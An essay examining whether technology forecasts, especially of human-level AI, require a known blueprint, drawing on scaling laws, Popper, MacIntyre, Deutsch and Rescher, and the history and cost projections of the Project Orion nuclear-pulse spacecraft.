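# Does forecasting a technology require a known engineering blueprint?

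## The argument that a technology without a design cannot be forecast

Technology forecasting means estimating what future machines will do, what they will cost and when they will exist. Much of the recent argument about it concerns artificial intelligence. Company heads, academic researchers and professional forecasters have put dates or probabilities on human-level AI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

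One objection would dispose of all these estimates at once. Its proponents hold that nobody can say when a technology will arrive, or what it will do, until somebody knows how to build it. What they find missing is a blueprint: a design specific enough that competent engineers could build from it and expect the result to work. A suspension bridge has one before the first cable goes up. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

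1. To forecast a technology, a forecaster needs a model of the steps that remain before it works.
2. Nobody can know those steps until somebody has a design.
3. Nobody has a design for human-level AI.
4. Therefore forecasts of human-level AI are guesses.

If a "guess" is a forecast made without a model of the remaining steps, the conclusion follows from the premises, so an objection has to target the premises, which are reasonable. A builder can say when a house will be finished because the plans list the foundations, the framing and the wiring, and because the builder has timed those jobs on other houses. Without plans, not knowing how many jobs remain is a worse problem than not knowing how long each one takes. The time to completion is a sum, t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N, where N is unknown, so good estimates of the first few terms give a lower bound on the total but no upper bound.

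Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described this position in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He said he could name the first two obstacles to human-level AI but could not say how many more there were. In May 2024, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he answered a call for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI by saying that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for anything cleverer than a cat. That remark is almost word for word the third premise, though he was arguing about research priorities, not dates.

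### The comparison with fusion power

Sceptics often compare AI with fusion power, which has the blueprint that AI lacks. One forum writer asked which of two unnamed technologies would arrive sooner. As the writer described them, physicists fully understand the laws governing the first, scientists agree that an existing design will work, and an international consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it. Nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether the second will work, most experts think the existing designs will fail at any size, and the largest projects spend tens of millions. The writer concluded that human-level AI was at least as far off as commercial fusion, and probably much further, and gave fusion less than an even chance of producing net energy by 2035, then the target date for the ITER reactor.

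Spending on AI has since risen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies are investing hundreds of billions in infrastructure. The comparison was also too generous to fusion. Scientists can agree that a reactor will release more energy than it takes in without agreeing that it will ever produce electricity at a useful price, and the predicted dates for fusion have slipped even though reactor designs exist.

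The argument also applies to sceptical forecasts. "Human-level AI will come after fusion" is a forecast about a technology with no blueprint. If the lack of a blueprint makes such forecasts guesses, the sceptic's "not for decades" is as much a guess as the enthusiast's "within five years", since the number of steps remaining is unknown and may be small.

Cole Donovan, a longtime fusion advocate who has worked on science policy at the White House, compares AI with fusion in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025). The promises made about AI are familiar to him from fusion, especially the promise that the hardest problems can wait. But fusion has a clear target, while with superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, he complains that "we really don't know where we're aiming". He adds that it is unclear how anyone would measure superintelligence,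 and that today's chips and models may not be the right way to reproduce what a brain does.

The problem arises before the design stage, because there is no agreed specification for a design to meet. This counts against any forecast that leaves "superintelligence" undefined, since nobody could score it. A forecaster can fix this by naming in advance a test that could prove the forecast wrong, with or without a blueprint.

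Oscar Davies applied this argument to a single case in the post *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel asked what would let machines learn as well as people do. Sutskever talked about value functions, which estimate how well a learner is doing partway through a task. When Patel asked again, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions on the question but could not discuss them freely.

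Davies complains that leading figures in AI pass over the engineering and spend their time on what the world will look like once the technology exists. A design may be withheld rather than missing, but an outsider cannot tell which, and has little reason to become more confident because of a design they cannot see. In this case Sutskever largely settled the question later in the interview, when he said of the systems under discussion that "we don't know how to build" them.

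### Three kinds of forecast

The word "forecast" in the first premise covers claims of quite different kinds, and the argument does not hit them equally hard.

A feasibility forecast is a claim that something can be built, with no date attached. A homeowner makes one by saying that the attic could become a bedroom. An arrival forecast is a claim about when something will first exist or first work, given as a date or as a probability by a date. The homeowner makes one by saying that the bedroom will be ready by Christmas. A level forecast is a claim about how high a measured quantity will be at a given date or input. A parent who has marked a child's height on the door frame every birthday can forecast another six centimetres by the next one without knowing anything about growth hormones.

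Sutskever made all three forecasts in one interview. His feasibility forecast was that machines can learn as well as people do, because people exist, which he called "a proof that it can be done". This is an existence proof, which uses a natural or earlier system to show that a capability is possible. The argument from missing blueprints does little to weaken it, because showing that something is possible doesn't require knowing how to build it. The existence proof has other weaknesses. Sutskever allowed that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the job harder, and a brain is not evidence that present-day chips are the way to do it.

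When Patel asked for a date, Sutskever said "5 to 20" years. He did not explain how he got that range, or why it should not be 5 to 20 months or 50 to 200 years. The argument is strongest here, because someone who says that the central problem is unsolved, and that its solution is not yet in view, cannot get such a range by adding up the remaining work. The range would need other support, perhaps from how long comparable research problems have taken.

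His level forecast concerned the method that companies already use to build AI, and it contains the standard reply to the whole argument.

### The reply from scale

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Data passes through a network of many layers of simple connected units, which loosely resemble the neurons in a brain. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct output and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that all of today's general-purpose AI models are made this way.

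Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, summed up the reply in a September 2024 essay when he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*) and that "AI is going to get better with scale" (quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). Sutskever told Patel that companies had found their results reliably improved when they enlarged a network together with its data and computing power. Companies liked this because the investment was low-risk, whereas research might produce nothing. Nobody had to work out beforehand how the larger network would do what it did.

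If that is right, the first premise is false for level forecasts. The parent at the door frame has only a run of pencil marks, with no model of the steps by which a child grows. The equivalent in AI is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a system's performance to its size or inputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) classes such formulas with the simple empirical laws of physics, such as Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. For more than half a century before Newton explained why Kepler's laws held, astronomers could use them to predict where a planet would be.

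The reply is a good one, but Altman drew more from it than it supports. In the same essay he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", while admitting that it could take longer. If a few thousand means 2,000 to 5,000, that is roughly five and a half to fourteen years. This is a forecast of a date, but the regularity behind it describes levels of a measured quantity. To derive a date from it, a forecaster has to know what level amounts to superintelligence, and no scaling law contains that number. Donovan's complaint about the missing measure applies most strongly to this step.

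Sutskever accepts the regularity but rejects the inference drawn from it. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives other evidence that the curve is only a partial guide. It notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so even a correct forecast of a model's average error may not show what the model will be able to do. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computing at the time of use. The original curve therefore accounts for less of the progress than it used to. Patel said in the interview that he knew of no equally clean relationship for the newer methods.

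### Two meanings of "no blueprint"

Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity. The claim that AI has no blueprint can mean that nobody has a method for building it, or that nobody understands why the method works. Researchers have a method for building deep learning systems but largely don't understand why it works.

The recipe is completely explicit. Simon and colleagues list its ingredients as an architecture (the arrangement of the network), a set of data, a measure of error to reduce, and a learning rule. In its simplest form the learning rule fits on one line:

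θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the network's weights at step t, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this small step toward lower error a very large number of times. Researchers can record every weight at every stage, and Simon and colleagues insist that nothing about the process is hidden. The result is hard to explain because it is so complex. They write that the field has no unified scientific account of why or how trained networks perform as they do, that its methods came largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

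Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same distinction in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. The model's internal mechanisms then develop from these choices, and developers understand them poorly. They cannot say precisely why a model picks one word over another, and they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour in advance.

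Whether such a recipe counts as a blueprint depends on what it is supposed to produce. Engineers can follow it and expect a language model with lower error than the last one, so it meets the definition for that purpose. For human-level AI, it meets the definition only if enlarging the recipe, or modifying it in ways already foreseeable, is enough. Altman thinks it more or less is, while Sutskever thinks it is not. People who have built these systems therefore disagree about the third premise, which sceptics tend to present as fact.

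People can build a technology without an explanation of why it works. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, and that trial and error produced aeroplanes ahead of much of aerodynamic theory. But the lack of an explanation may limit how long progress continues. The economic historian Joel Mokyr separates know-how, or "recipes", from knowledge of why a thing works, and the economics site Econlib summarises his view that recipes alone can run into dead ends. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, and the press release credits him with showing that innovations keep following one another only when people also have scientific explanations.

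With only a recipe and a rising curve, and no theory to explain them, a forecaster cannot tell where the curve will bend. A parent marking a child's height in pencil knows from other children that growth stops in the late teens, but forecasters of deep learning have no earlier case of its development to consult.

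## Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch on predicting inventions

The argument from missing blueprints has a more general ancestor in philosophy, which covers every kind of discovery. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, published it in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a polemic against thinkers, Marxists above all, who believed that history obeys laws and that they could work out its next stages. Popper called this belief historicism. He had developed the book's main arguments by 1935, but in his own judgement they showed only that historicism was a poor method. The preface offered a refutation. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out its five steps:

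1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". naimisha_forest explains that if somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He had written a separate proof, published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, that no scientific predictor, human or machine,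 can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods.

The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed that book for the London Review of Books and thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. That claim leaves room for partial or approximate predictions. Someone about to multiply 4,327 by 589 can't give the answer before working it out, but they can say that it will be odd and have six or seven digits. If their last few multiplications took two minutes each, they can also estimate when they will finish.

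Popper himself wrote that the argument leaves economists and others free to test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, which state simply that Y will take place. Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can make unconditional prophecies about eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but Popper held that human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. He also warned against confusing laws with trends, such as technical progress. A trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it needs an explanation before anyone can base an unconditional prediction on it.

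Some level forecasts made from scaling laws, such as "A network trained with ten times the computing power will make about this much less error," have the conditional form that Popper accepted, although he would have wanted to know why the formula holds. Others, such as "Error will be this low by 2030," are prophecies in his sense because they add a claim about how much computing power companies will buy by then.

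### Critics of the proof

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* contains the bluntest criticism. Popper defined future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now. This definition implies that nobody has future knowledge now, but not that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. That reason is true of any exam, including one on which every student gets full marks.

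The writer concedes that people will probably go on making discoveries that nobody foresaw, since they have made so many. This preserves Popper's conclusion in practice but somewhat weakens his method. He would have to extrapolate from the past to claim that discoveries will keep surprising people and changing history, and he would not allow the historicists that kind of inference. He could avoid this by claiming only that if there are unforeseen discoveries, nobody can foresee their effects, but then he would not have shown that the course of history is unpredictable.

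Other critics dispute how much the argument covers. Mises Wire points out that a person can know about one future development while being ignorant of most others, so Popper's reasoning does not rule out a Marxist being right about the end of capitalism. McDonough accepts the refutation only for certain forms of historicism, including the "scientific" Marxist sort. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed the book when it was new, objected in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959) that the growth of knowledge is itself a product of history. He argued that a discovery changes events only once a society accepts it, which depends on what that society needs and is able to do. This objection is the most useful one for forecasting technology, because people can often see a need long before they can see what will meet it.

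### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish moral philosopher, attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In 1972 he gave a talk on the sources of unpredictability in human affairs, which Syscoi's *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021) recommends. In *After Virtue* (1981) he gave the best-known illustration of Popper's argument.

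Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains that it has a rim, a hub, spokes and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because it has now been invented. To predict the invention, the speaker has to say what a wheel is, and MacIntyre holds that saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

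The wheel suits this argument better than most inventions would. Once someone has the idea of a disc turning on an axle, much of the intellectual work is done, though they may still be unable to cut a disc that is round enough or keep the axle from jamming. A description contains less than a blueprint. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. They could say that it would show moving pictures of distant events without working out the cathode-ray tube.

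So MacIntyre's argument applies to forecasts of how an invention will work, but not to forecasts of its date or effect, provided that the forecaster can describe the effect without describing the mechanism. The Stone Age forecaster could say, without mentioning wheels, that people will find a way to haul heavy loads with less effort. The listener would understand this, and neither of them would have invented anything.

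The two of them could have good evidence for it, too. They have seen an ox drag a sledge across a frozen lake with a load that it could not move on dry ground. The load weighs the same in both places, so most of the effort on dry ground must go into overcoming the rubbing of the runners against the earth. This existence proof supports a feasibility forecast, namely that hauling does not have to be as hard as it usually is. It also supports a rough level forecast. If somebody finds a way to get rid of most of the rubbing in summer, an ox should haul about as much then as it now does on the ice. For an arrival forecast they need something else, such as a memory of how often hauling has improved. If their people took up carrying poles, then sledges, then oxen, about a century apart, they have some reason to expect another improvement within the next century or two.

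They still could not foresee everything the wheel would lead to. Wheels need firm, fairly level ground, so the invention gave people a reason to build roads. Much later, millers used wheels turned by running water to grind grain. These consequences come from the mechanism, and another solution to the hauling problem, such as a canal, would have had different ones. Forecasting one measured effect, such as the load per ox, is therefore much safer than forecasting what the invention will do to society.

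Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, draws a similar distinction in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012), although he sides with the pessimists. He sees no inherent problem in predicting *that* somebody will make a certain discovery, but he rules out predicting its nature, since anyone who could predict a discovery in detail could make it at once. He is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than present science does, and that nobody can say how. His general rule is that a forecast becomes safer as it becomes less informative. For example, an observer may guess that a tree is 25 feet high, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30, and be absolutely certain that it is between one inch and 100 yards.

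The rule is sound, but a forecaster can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. A Stone Age chief deciding where to quarry stone wants to know how much an ox will haul and doesn't need the word "axle".

Rescher's best example of a failed forecast also illustrates this. The chemist Frederick Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs in his book *Science and Life*, and Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied that an appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap was "highly improbable". (Rescher dates the book to 1950, which must be a slip, as it came out in 1920.) Rescher tells the story to show how badly even leading scientists forecast science. Millikan was wrong, but Soddy correctly foresaw the effect without knowing the mechanism, since nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the reaction that atomic bombs use.

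Rescher makes the deeper point that many discoveries depend on concepts earlier people lacked, which the wheel example does not show. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics, and nobody in antiquity could have understood the half-life of californium, even if told what it was. In such cases nobody can state even the effect in advance. This seriously limits forecasts of science as a whole. It matters less for human-level AI, which people can already describe by pointing to what humans do. Still, the idea that makes it work may be one that nobody yet has the concepts to express.

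### Deutsch on prophecy and artificial general intelligence

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, took up Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and extended it to probabilities. According to Zender's notes on his ideas, Deutsch's main distinction is between prediction, which draws a conclusion from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events, Deutsch says, no good explanation can give the outcome "or the probability of an outcome". In such cases, he calls even a forecast of a 30 per cent chance prophecy.

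His reason is that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they could not have given them any probability, even a low one. This is convincing for the internet but less so for nuclear power, which Soddy was discussing within twenty years. People have already conceived of human-level AI and argued about it at length.

Deutsch's objection to probabilities extends beyond technology. In *Against Bayesianism*, his podcast interview with Deutsch, Walker introduces the objection's target as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. If a probability has to be derived from an explanation, as the chance that a radium atom will decay this year is derived from physics, then Deutsch is right that nobody has one for an invention. Most forecasters mean only that about 70 per cent of the many events they call "70 per cent" likely should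 happen, which anybody can check by counting. Whether forecasters can achieve this for inventions is an empirical question that a definition of knowledge can't settle.

Deutsch applied his views to AI in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He begins with the claim that the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can imitate anything a physical object does. He writes that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. Since brains are physical objects, he forecasts with complete confidence, and without a blueprint, that a suitable program could do what a brain does.

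He then says that six decades of work on artificial general intelligence had made no progress. One reader, in the forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, disagreed and cited the development of probabilistic models, including some kinds of neural network. Deutsch would not have counted these as progress, because he thinks the ability that matters is creating new explanations, and that it "cannot be specified" the way other features of a program can. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by listing the correct Fahrenheit output for each Celsius input. Nobody can list the acceptable outputs of a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, because whoever wrote the list would already have thought of those explanations, so they would no longer be new.

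Deutsch's argument has the same gap as MacIntyre's argument about the wheel, because a specification can be a test instead of a list. A locksmith can tell whether a key opens a lock without having known the key's shape, and a mathematician can check a proof that they could not have found. Deutsch answers that there is no mechanical test for a good explanation, and that judging one takes the same creativity as producing it. That may be true of theories of dark matter, but it is plainly untrue of much other intellectual work. How far his argument applies to a given AI system therefore depends on how much of the desired work people can check.

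Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* reports Deutsch's conclusion that AI needs a major breakthrough in understanding how human thought works, and that philosophers will have to help. He did not say that the breakthrough was far off. He argued that because humans can think in this way and apes cannot, the information needed to do so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore thought it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Deutsch is estimating the size of an invention whose content he does not know, which a strict reading of his own rule would seem to forbid. In terms of the sum of remaining steps, he is suggesting that N may be one, with no way of telling how long that step will take.

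In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, his later essay on the subject, Deutsch (2019) again emphasizes creativity. The editor introduces it by saying that Deutsch follows Popper in regarding theories as bold conjectures that people can test against evidence but cannot derive from it, and that he wants artificial general intelligence to be free to conjecture. A forum writer has since turned this into a case against language models. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, the writer says that these models remix their training text and originate no explanatory theories, and that general intelligence "will not emerge from scaling". People can test the first claim because it is about existing systems. The second is a forecast about the result of future research, and to know that it is true, the writer would need a theory of creativity, which on Deutsch's account nobody has.

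### How far past rates carry over

Defenders of Popper can grant that date and content are separate and still reject the Stone Age arrival forecast. The forecast rested on how often hauling had improved before, and nothing guarantees that the next improvement will take as long as the earlier ones. Popper's illustration, quoted on the website Farnam Street, is that the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict its transformation into a butterfly. Deutsch rejects the whole idea of getting knowledge of the future from the past, and calls it an "alleged process" in a passage reproduced in *Book Review*, an online review of *The Beginning of Infinity*.

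This objection is decisive against a forecaster who claims a guarantee. But it goes too far as an objection to estimates, because it would also rule out the house builder's completion date, which depends on how long earlier houses took as well as on the plans. A forecaster with a blueprint relies less on past rates but still needs them.

The defenders can fairly reply that bricklaying is much the same on every house, whereas every invention is new. How much this matters depends on how closely earlier cases resemble the one being predicted. People can predict that a caterpillar will become a butterfly because they have watched other caterpillars do so. Someone forecasting a better way to haul loads can draw on a few fairly similar cases. But to forecast human-level AI, people have to decide which earlier inventions it resembles, if any, and the methods that estimate a rate of discovery give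 different answers depending on that choice.

Rescher adds a harder problem, which is that nobody knows how much knowledge remains undiscovered, so nobody can work out what share of the total people already have. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the earth and how much of it they have explored. Without a similar estimate for knowledge, forecasters can't set a date by dividing the remaining distance by the speed, but they can still use a rate alone. Similarly, an angler who doesn't know how many fish are in a lake can still say how many a day's fishing usually brings in. But the angler won't know that the fish are running out until the catches shrink, and the old average becomes useless if somebody starts fishing with a net.

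## Project Orion: a detailed spacecraft design that was never built

If forecasts of AI are unreliable because there is no design to work from, forecasts of a technology that has a design should be more reliable. Project Orion is a useful test of this. Between 1958 and 1965, a group of American physicists and engineers designed a spaceship that would fly to Mars and Saturn by exploding nuclear bombs behind itself. They worked out its size, speed and cost and announced when it would fly, but nobody built it.

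### How the ship would have worked

A rocket gains speed by throwing material backward, and the more slowly the material leaves, the more of it the rocket has to carry. Gas leaves a chemical rocket at about 3 kilometres per second. Freeman Dyson, a Princeton physicist who worked on Orion, explained in *Interstellar Transport* (1968) that each extra 3 kilometres per second of rocket speed multiplies the launch weight by about four. Landing on the Moon and coming home takes five such steps, so the rocket has to weigh 4⁵, or 1,024, tons for every ton that returns. A nuclear reactor can heat the gas further so that it leaves faster, but the engine must not melt. Dyson put the resulting limit on exhaust speed at about 8 kilometres per second in *Death of a Project* (1965).

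Orion would get round this limit by burning its fuel outside the ship. Nance, Burke and Woodcock (1965), in *Orion Space Propulsion*, describe a cycle that the ship would repeat about once a second:

1. The ship ejects a small nuclear bomb packed with inert material, such as plastic.
2. The bomb explodes behind the ship and turns the material into plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Much of the plasma flies toward the ship.
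3. The plasma strikes a large metal disc, the pusher plate, and drives it forward.
4. Shock absorbers between the plate and the rest of the ship soften the blow enough for a crew to stand it, then return the plate to its place for the next bomb.

Heat from the plasma would damage only a surface layer of the plate, a few thousandths of an inch thick. Nance and colleagues put the temperature of the plasma against the plate at about 120,000 degrees, but only for a few hundred millionths of a second, too short for the heat to get far into the metal. Even on a voyage with several thousand explosions, the plate would touch the plasma for less than a second in total.

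### From a calculation to a test flight

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed the idea in 1946. In *On a Method of Propulsion of Projectiles*, Everett and Ulam (1955) made calculations for an uncrewed saucer about 10 metres across that would weigh 12 tons after using up its bombs and propellant. In one example, 30 bombs push a vehicle with a starting weight of 57 tons to about 11 kilometres per second, enough to escape the Earth. Each explosion would accelerate it at roughly 10,000 times the force of gravity. Everett and Ulam had not studied whether any structure could survive that, and they left the heating of the base to a later report. They thought that keeping the saucer stable would probably be a major problem.

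Theodore Taylor, a bomb designer who had moved from Los Alamos to General Atomic in California, took up the idea after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. He added the shock absorbers, which cut the acceleration from 10,000 g to less than 10 g. He also made the ship far bigger, because a larger ship spreads a bomb's energy over a larger volume and so faces lower pressures. Make's *Project Orion* (2007) describes the ship Taylor proposed to the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency early in 1958. It would weigh 4,000 tons, including a 1,000-ton pusher plate, stand as high as a 20-storey building and carry 2,600 bombs. The agency gave him just under a million dollars to begin.

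About 800 explosions would lift this ship from the ground into an orbit 300 miles up. George Dyson, Freeman's son, writes in *Project Orion* (2001) that each would add about 20 miles per hour. The total, 16,000 miles per hour, is a little less than the speed of a satellite at that height, so the figures are roughly consistent.

On 12 November 1959 the team flew a model nicknamed Hot Rod, which used chemical explosives instead of nuclear ones. According to a letter to Dyson, quoted in his memoir extract in American Heritage (1980), six charges went off in order and the model floated down unharmed by parachute. Taylor guessed by eye that it reached 100 metres. New Atlas gives 56 metres, close to the 200 feet (61 metres) in Nance and colleagues' paper. The model stayed stable through the series of explosions without tumbling, which addressed one of Everett and Ulam's worries.

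Whether the plate would melt was harder to settle. By 1961 a computer program had confirmed that the plate would lose a tolerable amount of surface, and the team then checked the program against jets of plasma driven by ordinary explosives. Nance and colleagues admit that these jets had about the right temperature and pressure but were too slow, and that only underground nuclear explosions could answer the question in enough detail. The team never got permission for nuclear tests.

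According to Make, the project's final report stated that seven years of work had revealed "no technical reason" why the concept would be impractical. Dyson was more guarded in 1968, writing that "nobody can be sure if our schemes were sound". Engineers could have started work from the Orion drawings, but their confidence in the plate would have depended partly on an experiment that nobody had done. Orion was therefore slightly short of a full blueprint, but much closer to one than the 1955 saucer.

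### "Saturn by 1970"

In November 1958, one of the agency's contract monitors noted Taylor's estimate that a finished ship could be ready by 1963 or 1964 for about $500 million. George Dyson quotes the note and the team's slogan, "Saturn by 1970". New Atlas also mentions a voyage to Mars planned for 1965, while Freeman Dyson remembered the plan as Mars and Venus by 1968.

None of these voyages took place. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 with chemical rockets, and nobody has travelled to another planet. The first spacecraft to orbit Saturn was Cassini, an uncrewed probe that arrived in 2004.

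In the memoir extract that American Heritage printed, Dyson insisted that the team had meant the slogan seriously: "We really believed we could do it if we were given the chance." The "if" makes this a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. Nobody gave the team the chance, so the passing of 1970 did not refute it. But forecasting in 1958 whether people would reach Saturn's moons by 1970 also required estimating how likely the government was to pay for the ship, which could not be worked out from the drawings.

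The dates may also have been too early even on their own terms. In 1958 the team expected to reach Saturn in twelve years. In *Death of a Project*, after seven years of increasingly detailed work, Dyson imagined a scientist hearing that Orion might permit close observations of Jupiter and Saturn fifteen years later, for "only a few billion dollars". The comparison is loose, because by then the team was designing smaller ships that would ride into space on Saturn rockets, and the later price may cover more than Taylor's did. Still, if the team had been closing in on its goal, the wait should have been shorter by 1965, but it had grown from twelve years to fifteen.

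### Why the project died

The money ran out in January 1965, after the government had spent about $10 million. In *Death of a Project*, Dyson blamed four groups, all of which he thought had decent motives. The Defense Department saw Orion as an Air Force extravagance with no military use. The heads of NASA, the civilian space agency, feared a spectacular public failure, such as a shipload of bombs going off over Florida. Most promoters of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground had never heard of Orion, but the treaty made its flights illegal. Scientists in general thought propulsion was a job for engineers. Dyson called Orion's end the first time in modern history that politics had suppressed a major expansion of technology.

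He told the story differently in a 1998 interview, published as Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*. He had spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the government's disarmament agency, where he plotted the number of nuclear tests per year since 1945 and found that it was doubling about every three years. He decided that this could not go on and that only a treaty would stop it, and he worked for the treaty knowing that it meant giving up Orion. He told Retro Report that he also testified for it in the Senate. The 1965 article lists the treaty's promoters among those responsible for ending Orion but does not mention that he was one of them.

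Dyson's curve was a trend extrapolation. He found the result intolerable and concluded that somebody would have to break the trend.

Dyson also worried about fallout. According to Make, a full mission would have added about 1 per cent to the fallout from the weapons tests of the time. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who worked on the project, recalls in *Reflections on Project Orion* (2020) that Dyson expected a typical flight to cause at least one cancer death, and that this made him less enthusiastic about the project.

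The ship has since lost its purpose as well. In a 2012 foreword, which Bernstein reproduces, Dyson pointed out that a few robotic spacecraft weighing about a ton each can now survey a planet as well as an Orion crew could have with a thousand tons of cargo. If we were given an Orion today, he wrote, "we would not know what to do with it". Even when a design specifies what a machine can do, whether anyone will want the machine depends partly on what other people invent in the meantime.

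### Dating a starship by economic growth

Three years after the cancellation, Dyson made a different kind of forecast. The physicist Edward Purcell had written in 1960 that talk of travelling around the universe belonged back "on the cereal box". Dyson agreed that Purcell had ruled out return trips to other stars lasting about ten years or less, but in *Interstellar Transport* he asked how long a slower voyage would take with 1968 technology and what it would cost.

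Dyson worked out two ships, one pessimistic and one optimistic, each limited by a different physical constraint. The pessimistic ship absorbs the heat of every explosion without melting. With one-megaton bombs, this requires about five million tons of copper, which Dyson spread into a bowl 20 kilometres across and one millimetre thick. The bowl has to cool for about 100 seconds after each blast. He called this design "a huge spidery affair" and valued it mainly as proof that such a ship was possible.

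The optimistic ship lets a thin protective coating boil away, as Orion's would have done, so the limit comes from its shock absorbers rather than from heat. Steel or nylon can store only so much energy per gram before it breaks. Dyson calculated that a single explosion could therefore add no more than about 30 metres per second to the ship's speed, however large the bomb. At one explosion every three seconds, the crew would feel their normal weight.

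| | Pessimistic ship | Optimistic ship |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded weight | 40 million tons | 400,000 tons |
| One-megaton bombs | 30 million | 300,000 |
| Total change of speed | 1,000 km/s | 10,000 km/s |
| Time spent firing bombs | about 100 years | about 10 days |
| Time to pass the nearest star system | about 1,300 years | about 130 years |
| Fuel cost, in years of US national product | 1 | 0.1 |

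In the optimistic case, 300,000 explosions that each add 30 metres per second give a total of 9,000 kilometres per second, which Dyson rounded up. His speeds count both speeding up and braking, however. A ship that stops at its destination must save half its bombs for slowing down, so it travels at about half the listed speed and the voyage takes about twice as long as the table shows.

Dyson then used economic growth to estimate when such a ship would be affordable. The optimistic ship would cost about $100 billion, and he wrote that nobody in his right mind would build one while that was a large fraction of the national product. The United States was already buying Saturn V moon rockets at about $100 million each, so if the economy became a thousand times larger, a starship would be no more of a burden than a Saturn V was in 1968. Dyson assumed growth of 4 per cent a year, put the wait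 at about 200 years, and predicted that the first interstellar voyages would begin then, "barring a catastrophe".

In general, if the ship costs C, the country will spend A on such a thing today, and both the economy and that budget grow at a yearly rate g, the wait in years is

t = ln(C/A) / ln(1 + g)

With Dyson's numbers this is ln(1,000) / ln(1.04), or 176 years. He rounded generously. Other growth rates give very different dates:

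| Growth per year | Years until the economy is 1,000 times larger | First voyage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142 | 2110 |
| 4% | 176 | 2144 |
| 3% | 234 | 2202 |
| 2% | 349 | 2317 |
| 1% | 694 | 2662 |

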